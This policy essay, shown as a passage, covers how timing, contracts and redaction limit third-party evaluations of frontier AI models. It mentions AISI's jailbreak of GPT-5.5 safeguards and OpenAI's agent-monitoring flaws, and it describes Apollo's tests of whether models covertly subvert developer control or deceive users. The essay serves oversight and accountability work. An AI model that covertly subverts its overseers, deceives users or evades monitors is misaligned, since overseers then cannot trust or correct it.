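The report is therefore worth 6.2 to the customer. If it arrives after an irreversible decision, it is worth nothing, however good the evaluator's work was.

If the evaluator catches only 20% of flaws, the customer can expect 8.2, and the report is worth only 0.2. Below 18%, the customer would do better to ignore the evaluator's warnings, because it would lose more by rejecting sound systems than it would save by avoiding flawed ones. The good report and the poor one may look the same, so the customer needs the evaluator's error rates along with its verdict. If an evaluator publishes its verdict in March and its track record in December, customers can't tell how far to trust the verdict until December.

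A customer can also use error rates to decide how long to wait for a report. Suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over a year, after which the system is obsolete. If the alternative is to adopt the system immediately and never see a report, it is worth waiting up to about five months for the evaluator who catches 80% of flaws, but only about nine days for the one who catches 20%.

A customer that can drop the system later may not need to wait for the better report. If it adopts the system now and the report arrives after three months, it gains at a yearly rate of 8 for the first quarter and 14.2 for the rest. That comes to about 12.7 over the year, so the customer still gets three-quarters of the report's value. This wouldn't work if a flaw did its damage all at once, for instance by leaking patients' records in the first week.

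### How little time evaluators get

In April 2025, METR disclosed that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. It expected better performance with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* clarifies that METR wasn't complaining that OpenAI had cut its testing time since o1, the previous major reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) said the work took 15 days and used versions of the model earlier than the final one. Two months before, METR had received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release.

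METR's statement was useful because readers could tell which way the result was likely to be wrong. But it came out with the release, after OpenAI had made its decision, though customers could still take it into account. According to OpenAI's summary, METR also thought that outsiders can offer only limited assurance if they test a model after its training has finished. On that view, even a prompt report on a finished model comes rather late.

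Evaluators still often have little time to test a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had four days with Astra in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

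Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. A short test therefore lowers the share of flaws that the evaluator catches, and a change in that share reduced the report's value to the customer from 6.2 to 0.2.

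Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. If evaluators can see the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word, they need fewer attempts to measure its performance precisely. However, Charnock and colleagues caution that such access doesn't replace time, because evaluators need time to use it. A longer test isn't always better either, because a developer may change a model so much during 20 business days that the evaluator's results no longer describe the version it releases.

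### What governments found before GPT-5.5's release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Before that, it gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Customers could read a summary of both institutes' capability findings on release day, which is better than the disclosure for many evaluations.

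AISI also tested the safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration issue. OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified.

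Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That seems slightly too strong because OpenAI pointed to work by outsiders, though readers depended on OpenAI's account of it. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may have been robust and that OpenAI monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

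AISI told OpenAI about the jailbreak early enough for OpenAI to respond, but AISI couldn't say by release day whether the response had worked. Paskov's cycle of testing, fixing and testing again stopped before the second test. An evaluator can make this less likely by agreeing in advance on a date after which the developer won't change the safeguards, with enough days left for a retest. If the developer misses the date, the evaluator should say at release that it hasn't verified the fix.

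Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, linked to AISI's own report on GPT-5.5 on 30 April, a week after the model's release. Customers who adopted it in that first week had to rely on OpenAI's summary and press coverage.

### Whether developers respond

Reporting before release helps only if the developer acts on the report. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that developers do this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

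The researchers judged 179 of the findings to involve significant risk, using criteria they had set in advance. For 154 of these findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments weren't much more responsive. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

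The 86% figure counts a company as not having responded even if it quietly fixed the flaw or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so it doesn't show that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. It also combines findings from before release with findings from long afterwards, so we can't use it to judge whether developers respond better to early warnings. The Belfer Center researchers claim only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

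An outsider choosing a model can't tell whether a problem has been fixed if the fix isn't made public. Evaluators could help, with little effort, by adding a few lines to every adverse finding: the date they told the developer, what the developer said it would do (or that it didn't respond), and whether anyone has retested the model. They could update those lines later without revising the rest of the report.

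### Delay and coordinated disclosure

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to wait before publishing. They may need to check a surprising result, since a false accusation can hurt a developer and a later correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original. They may want to give the developer time to fix a flaw. And some details may be a security risk even after a fix. (Developers' reviews of drafts cause further delay.)

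None of these reasons justifies waiting indefinitely. A second person can usually repeat a surprising test within days, and a security risk usually justifies withholding only the dangerous details. An evaluator that delays a report should therefore record its reason and its expected publication date. The delay should be much shorter than the year or more that US rules allow for rating histories.

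Computer security researchers have a well-established compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company privately and names a date for publication. The company uses the time to write and distribute a fix. The two can publish sooner if the company finishes early, but the researcher normally publishes at the deadline even if it hasn't finished. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies a standard 90 days.

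Without a disclosure deadline, the company decides how long its customers stay ignorant of the flaw, and it can avoid embarrassment by waiting. If the researcher published immediately, attackers would learn of the flaw before anyone had a fix. A deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw and a reason to finish before it becomes public. This works only if the researcher can publish without the company's permission, and many AI evaluators can't.

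AI evaluators would have to adapt the practice. Before a model's release, few people are exposed to its flaws, so the release date is a natural deadline. If the evaluator hasn't confirmed a fix by then, it can disclose that the flaw exists but withhold the details. After release, 90 days seems too long for a weak safeguard on a model that the developer hosts, since OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times before launch. Two to four weeks might be enough. A flaw that requires retraining could take longer to fix, and the evaluator could allow one extension if the developer limits access in the meantime.

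Some flaws cannot be completely fixed, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. When the disclosure deadline arrives, the evaluator can still publish how serious the flaw is and how much effort it took to find. Reporting that a jailbreak took six hours of expert work, for example, is useful to a buyer but gives an attacker little help. If people can download the model, the evaluator may never be able to publish the working prompt, because old copies will remain vulnerable to it.

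### Interim statements

An evaluator that can't finish testing before the decision could publish what it knows so far. A good interim statement would name the version tested, list confirmed problems and unfinished tests, and give the date of the next statement. AISI did something similar on 1 October 2026, after models had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. It published the changes it had made to its own security and the work that remained.

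Readers may mistake a provisional finding for a final one. Suppose the evaluator in the customer's example has caught 20% of flaws after a week and will have caught 80% by the end, with the same false-alarm rate at both points. A clean interim result lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 10% to only 9%, while a clean final result lowers it to 2.4%. But many people would take both results to mean "no problems found", and a developer could quote the interim one in its advertising.

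Further testing won't change the fact that a jailbreak worked, but it may reveal flaws that earlier tests missed. Interim statements are therefore better suited to warnings than to reassurance. An evaluator that reports finding nothing so far should say roughly what share of flaws it would expect to have caught by then.

AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 show how provisional results can change. In OpenAI's system card, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts and scored 66.7% on expert hacking tasks, second among all models. About a week later, *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gave the figures as 2 of 10 and 71.4%, the latter narrowly ahead of the 68.6% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

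Anyone who had chosen between the two models based on that ranking would have had reason to reconsider within days. But the ranking never meant much, because the system card gave a margin of error of nearly 16 points for the 66.7%. Both sets of figures supported the more important finding that GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete the whole attack. Interim statements are much safer when evaluators choose wording that would still hold after an ordinary change in the numbers.

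Publishing early can also increase false alarms. If a test wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, but an evaluator checks the accumulating results at five evenly spaced points and publishes as soon as one looks alarming, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Medical researchers who check a trial before it ends limit this risk by fixing the dates in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. Evaluators could do the same. They could also stop a test once the estimate is precise enough, whatever the result, which is roughly how AISI's open-source tool optstop works.

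The final report should replace the interim statement at the same web address, with the old text still available below it. The interim statement should have an expiry date at the top, so that readers don't treat a provisional result as final if the evaluator never finishes.

### When a report goes stale

An accurate, timely report can still mislead someone who reads it later. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on safeguards that OpenAI had changed by launch. The Decoder, covering AISI's findings, reported that no model had yet completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Within weeks, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack. The new version also did better at hacking in general than the one in AISI's published report, although both had the same name.

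A finding can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated attack and found that performance was still improving at that limit. A user with a bigger budget might therefore succeed at attacks that failed in AISI's test. The people using the model may also change. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that a model's uses and who has access to it matter too. An assessment made when only vetted security firms can use a model may no longer hold once anyone can subscribe.

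An expiry date is the simplest protection. Suppose a developer makes an important change every 60 days on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a finding still describes the current version after t days is e^(−t/60), or 61% after 30 days and 22% after 90. It falls to half after about 42 days. An evaluator could estimate the rate from the developer's past updates and set the expiry date accordingly. But a date alone won't help if the developer removes a safeguard the day after the report, so the evaluator should also list changes that would end the finding early, as Audit Cards allow:

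> This finding covers version 2.1 with the safeguards in force on 1 March 2027. It expires on 12 April 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, removes a safeguard or opens access to the public.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards include a field that shows whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. Developers fill it in voluntarily, and it doesn't appear on the card if they leave it blank, so readers can't assume that an unmarked result is current.

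An update duty would go further by requiring the evaluator to revise its finding after an important change. Readers would get a new finding rather than just a warning that the old one had lapsed, but this would take more work, and the developer would have to tell the evaluator about changes and renew its access. To limit the work, the evaluator could rerun a small set of its most informative tests on each new version and repeat the full evaluation only if those results changed. If the developer refused access, the evaluator could still mark the finding as unverified for the current version.

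A favourable finding should expire once its assumptions fail, as Brundage and colleagues propose for all findings, but an adverse finding should stay on the record, marked with the version it applied to, until someone retests the model. If adverse findings lapsed automatically, a developer could wait for the expiry date and then say that no current report criticised its model. So few responses to serious findings are documented that we also have little reason to assume an old flaw is gone.

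## How contracts and redaction limit what evaluators can publish

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish parts of a report, even if the report is finished on time. The evaluator receives the model, logs and interviews under an access agreement, a contract that usually also limits what it may do with them.

The broadest limit is confidentiality. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the AI company's consent. The effect depends on the definition of "confidential". If it covers everything the company hasn't published, the evaluator needs consent to report almost anything interesting, because evaluations are meant to uncover such information.

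Developers often read the report before it comes out. A developer with a right to comment can point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what the text says. A developer with a right to redact can remove passages, and one with a right of approval can block the whole report.

The developer can also end an evaluator's access or decline to renew it, so it has influence even when the contract gives the evaluator complete editorial freedom. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Independent funding only partly reduces this influence. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can do without developers' fees, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

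### Control over facts and control over conclusions

Suppose an evaluator writes, "The company's monitoring is inadequate because it checks only 40% of what its agents do." The company might ask the evaluator to remove the figure because it could help an attacker. Readers would still learn that the monitoring is inadequate, but they would have to trust the evaluator's judgment. If the company could instead change "inadequate" to "still developing", readers would be misled about what the evaluator concluded.

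In September 2026 both companies promised not to interfere with evaluators' conclusions. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Neither phrase rules out control over facts, which a developer can use to weaken a conclusion without changing it. The developer can remove so much evidence from a report that the conclusion looks like mere opinion. It can also limit what the evaluator is able to report by deciding beforehand which logs it sees and which staff it meets.

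### The October 2026 negotiations

In mid-October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's pledge. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The parties had also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

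Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

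Anthropic's reply confirms the main claim for new evaluators. Anthropic is right that newcomers are more likely to misunderstand a system or reveal a secret, but a right to comment would deal with misunderstandings and a right to redact would deal with secrets. A right of approval also lets the company block a report that is accurate and reveals nothing sensitive. New evaluators that hope to become established therefore have a reason to avoid writing a report the company might block.

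The standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters doesn't match one of its recent agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to review the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some previous evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future. The review took place two months before OpenAI's reply to Reuters, so the practice may have changed since.

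### The agreements that followed

On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators can publicly challenge. Those at the third also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

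METR is at the third level. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that it encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. In return, METR doesn't share the team's work with its own researchers on other Anthropic projects.

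SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, imposing cooling-off periods and timing publication, but the terms differ a good deal from one evaluator to another.

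| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Main limit on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say |
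| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | The scope, which leaves out other runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Goodfire will publish findings too, but Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside check, so it probably shouldn't count as a fourth independent verdict.

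*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment, examining a handful of models and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

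The ban on publishing internal results could badly mislead readers. If Transluce found that the internal model deceives its users and the released ones don't, its public results would leave out the deception. Transluce can limit the damage by disclosing that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee could act on a bad result, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

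Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each evaluator. Some variation is reasonable, since a study of one training run needs different material from a review of test quality, but there is less reason for the grounds for redaction to vary. Transluce's redaction clause covers "non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so it could apply to most of Transluce's evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic handles redaction much better, because METR can compare each redaction with a list that both sides accepted before anyone knew the findings.

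### Apollo's two reports and the attestation rule

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

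Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on the other three claims. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Listing those questions is valuable because OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

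Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The limit on OpenAI's requests would stop it from deleting a criticism that contains no secrets. But the worst findings will often include confidential details, and nobody can prove whether a company removed a passage to protect those details or to hide the criticism. So Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably more useful than OpenAI's promise about its motives.

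A separate rule applies to anything Apollo learns from talking to OpenAI staff. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can establish it independently, say from logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the fact, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

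This rule is defensible because employees misremember things or describe plans that nobody carried out. An evaluator that published rumours would deserve little trust. A formal statement is also better evidence than an informal remark, because the company can be held accountable if the statement proves false.

A refusal is ambiguous. OpenAI might decline because the rumour is wrong, or because the fact is a trade secret or embarrassing. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it asked for, since one refusal in forty requests means something different from six in eight. The agreement could also treat silence after a fixed number of days as a refusal, so that OpenAI couldn't avoid a refusal by never replying.

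The rule may also discourage people from talking. If only three employees knew about the monitor, Apollo's request for an attestation would narrow the source to those three. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to others. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the firings could have a further chilling effect, whether or not they were justified. All three researchers say the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

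Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Pre-approved employees can still do this, but METR's team at Anthropic seems much more likely to hear something it didn't know to ask about.

### How METR and Redwood edited the Hugging Face report

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best public example of how these pressures affect a report. OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, but they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to work from the incomplete set.

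The investigators were short of time. They also couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The investigators had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". These limits may well have kept more from readers than the redactions did.

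OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that these changes left out nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Changes in emphasis can be harmless, and a developer's comments often make a report clearer and more accurate. But emphasis affects what busy readers remember. An investigator could move a serious failure from the first page to the twelfth without removing any facts, and still truthfully say that the conclusions hadn't changed.

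METR and Redwood also said that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents. This is defensible, because a slightly milder report that leads to ten more investigations might do more for safety than a blunt one that leads to none. But readers can't tell how much milder the report became, and METR and Redwood may not know either, because people who expect an objection often soften a sentence before anyone objects.

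Evaluators could deposit a complete draft with a trusted third party before the developer reads it, then publish a short list of the substantive changes that followed. This would make later changes visible, but it wouldn't reveal what the evaluators softened while drafting. Agreeing on access before an incident occurs would address that problem better, because the developer couldn't decide afterwards whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues count such advance arrangements among the main benefits of embedded evaluation, though they emphasise the faster response.

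### What evaluators demand and what developers fear

The open letter on embedded evaluators calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to put in a contract, because a company that dislikes a report can wait for the agreement to expire and choose a different evaluator.

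Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. With a common standard, readers can check where an evaluation fell short instead of comparing every contract from scratch. But evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, so it doesn't bind a developer that refuses the conditions, and developers could complain that it reflects only one side's interests. OpenAI published its own list in September, with four areas for assessment and seven principles. The principles include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

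Developers have serious reasons for wanting confidentiality. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a competitor, even unintentionally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that it may not be feasible to replicate a test exactly if doing so would reveal a company's sensitive techniques, and that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit them. Evaluators are also targets for attackers, who in 2026 stole one of METR's keys for accessing public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

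Charnock and colleagues add that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that harm their reputation or get them into legal trouble. That worry has become realistic, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and cited the Hugging Face incident. But it is a poor reason for redaction, because improprieties are among the things the public most needs evaluators to report.

Most of developers' legitimate fears concern secrets that evaluators could carry away in memory or on a laptop. Charnock and colleagues list remedies including supervised work, separate rooms, limits on what evaluators take off site, vetting, and cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere. None of these gives the developer any say over the evaluator's conclusions. A developer that has adopted them has a weaker case for approving reports, because the only secrets left to protect are those in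 the text, and it can remove them with a narrow right to redact.

### A duty to report redactions and unanswered questions

If developers may redact facts but not conclusions, evaluators could at least be required to report what is missing. Charnock and colleagues propose part of this requirement. Evaluators would say whether any redactions are material to the report's conclusions, and developers would give evaluators a specific reason whenever they refuse access. Similarly, Transluce has agreed to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

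METR has also reviewed redactions in reports that Anthropic wrote itself. In October 2025 Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) judged the redactions in another Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discloses that its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version of a third report, and it tries to mark the conclusions that depend on nonpublic evidence. These reviews show that an evaluator can describe and judge what was withheld without revealing it. Evaluators may find it harder to be as frank about redactions to their own reports.

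Most current agreements give evaluators a right to disclose redactions rather than a duty, and the difference is substantial. Suppose developers remove something material from 30% of reports. If evaluators may never mention it, a report that mentions no redactions has a 30% chance of missing something material. If they may mention it but only half of those affected do, perhaps because the others want to stay on good terms with the developer, the chance is still about 18%. If they must mention it and all comply, the chance is zero. A duty also makes disclosure less awkward for the evaluator, because the developer can't take a compulsory statement as a hostile act.

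A useful statement could be very short:

> The developer removed seven passages, five for security and two to protect trade secrets. We think one of these removals was unjustified. Two of the seven passages contained evidence for our second conclusion, which readers can't fully assess without them. The developer answered 41 of our 46 questions, declined three and had not replied to the other two after ten business days.

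This would meet nearly all of the developers' legitimate needs, because it contains no secrets. In rare cases, even the location of a redaction or the reason for it could reveal confidential information, and the evaluator could then report only the total number of redactions. A developer could dispute the label "unjustified" without making the passage public, either by replying in general terms or by asking a third party that both sides trust to read the passage and judge who is right.

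A statement that evidence was withheld would meet the evaluators' demands less completely. Readers would know that evidence was missing but would still have to trust the conclusion, so the statement can't replace evidence that a developer could safely have released. It also wouldn't reveal changes of tone or protect an evaluator from losing its access. A developer could still drop a critical evaluator, but the public would know if the evaluator extended its duty to disclose to cover when an agreement ends, which side ended it and whether a report was pending.

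### When confidentiality hides the track record

A contract can also stop an evaluator from publishing even one-line verdicts from its past reviews. The most restrictive option Charnock and colleagues describe is to publish nothing about a review, not even that it took place. Under Anthropic's first level of access, a verdict becomes public only if Anthropic approves. Transluce can't include its verdicts on internal-only models in its public record under the present agreement. METR and Redwood's 61-page report contains judgments that outsiders can't score.

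These gaps matter most when developers choose them, because the missing verdicts won't be a random sample. Suppose an evaluator has assessed 50 models. It passed 40, of which 4 later proved dangerous, and failed 10, of which 5 proved sound. Developers would rather not publicise the 4 dangerous models that passed or the 5 that the evaluator correctly failed. If they block all nine, the public record consists of 36 correct passes and 5 false alarms. Every entry would be true, but the evaluator would appear never to miss a danger and always to be wrong when it warns of one. In fact, it missed 4 of the 9 dangerous models, and half its warnings were correct.

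This is an extreme case, but a milder version could easily arise without anyone planning it, since each developer would be protecting itself. The evaluator can't correct the impression later without breaking its contracts. It also may not know the outcomes, because once an evaluator's access ends, a developer that discovers a flaw internally has no obligation to tell the evaluator that missed it.

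Before starting work, when it has the most bargaining power, an evaluator should negotiate the right to publish its track record. It could ask to publish the date, the type of system, the verdict and the eventual outcome after a fixed delay, even if the report stays secret. The developer could ask to remain unnamed, though readers would often guess who it was. The contract could also require the developer to tell the evaluator about relevant flaws it finds within, say, a year of the verdict.

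If the developer refuses all of this, the evaluator can still ask to include the assessment in a public count. An evaluator that lists 41 verdicts and adds that nine more are confidential reveals almost nothing about any developer. Readers can then see that up to nine of the confidential verdicts could be passes for dangerous models, and can ask the evaluator why so much of its record is missing.

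## Which requirements can be met now, and what laws already ask

An evaluator has to negotiate with each developer over what it may publish, unless a law specifies this. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that will require evaluators to disclose their methods and, in some cases, their conflicts of interest. Neither state requires evaluators to report how often they have been right. The laws mostly call evaluators "auditors" and focus more on whether a company follows its own safety rules than on what its models can do.

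### Laws already passed

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Another California law already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a review of whether Anthropic follows its framework would probably count as a covered audit. The definition probably excludes tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, such as METR's test of Opus 5.5.

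An evaluator that registers must give the state its certifications, a description of its services, and a standard operating procedure, all of which the state will publish. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims the evaluator makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. An evaluator that advertises 95% accuracy would have to explain where the figure comes from. This is the closest either state comes to asking for a track record, but an evaluator can avoid this requirement by making no such claims.

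The second California law, SB 813, lets the state designate evaluators as independent verification organizations, though no developer has to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules. Designated evaluators then report every year to a state agency and the Legislature, and the first reports will probably arrive in 2029. The reports must summarise the evaluator's methods and describe any change in its funding or governance that affects its independence. The state can suspend an evaluator for conduct that casts doubt on its competence. A run of wrong verdicts might qualify, but nobody is required to collect the verdicts.

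Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory and their results public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

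| Law | What the evaluator must disclose | To whom | By when | Evidence of past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405, registration | Operating procedure, standards, certifications, services | The state, which publishes it | On registering, from January 2029; changes within 90 days | Only the basis for any claims about its protocols |
| California AB 1405, audit report | Scope, results, deficiencies, limitations | The audited company | After each audit, with no fixed deadline | None |
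| California SB 813 | Qualifications and methods; later, changes in methods, funding and governance | A state agency; the Legislature also gets the yearly report | On applying, then yearly, starting at least 12 months after designation | No explicit item |
| Illinois SB 315 | Findings, staff, conflicts of interest, methodology, information reviewed | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Yearly audits from January 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt | None, though the auditor needs "demonstrated competence" |

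California's law requires the auditor to describe the limits of its work, including anything in scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access, but only the audited company has to receive that description. Illinois's law requires the report to be made public but doesn't list limitations among the required contents. An auditor working for the same developer in both states could make the limitations public by writing one report that satisfies both laws.

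The states also treat redactions differently. Under SB 813, an evaluator that redacts its yearly report must say in any published version what kind of material it removed and why. AB 1405 allows "reasonable redactions" of trade secrets from the operating procedure and doesn't require the evaluator to explain them. In Illinois, the developer redacts the auditor's report and writes the explanation, so readers may not learn whether the auditor thought a redaction was justified. The state can request the report, but it is entitled only to a redacted version.

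The states' rules on keeping evidence could conflict. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, while California will require auditors to keep for ten years the documents that show the basis of their results. Depositing a sealed copy with a third party might satisfy both.

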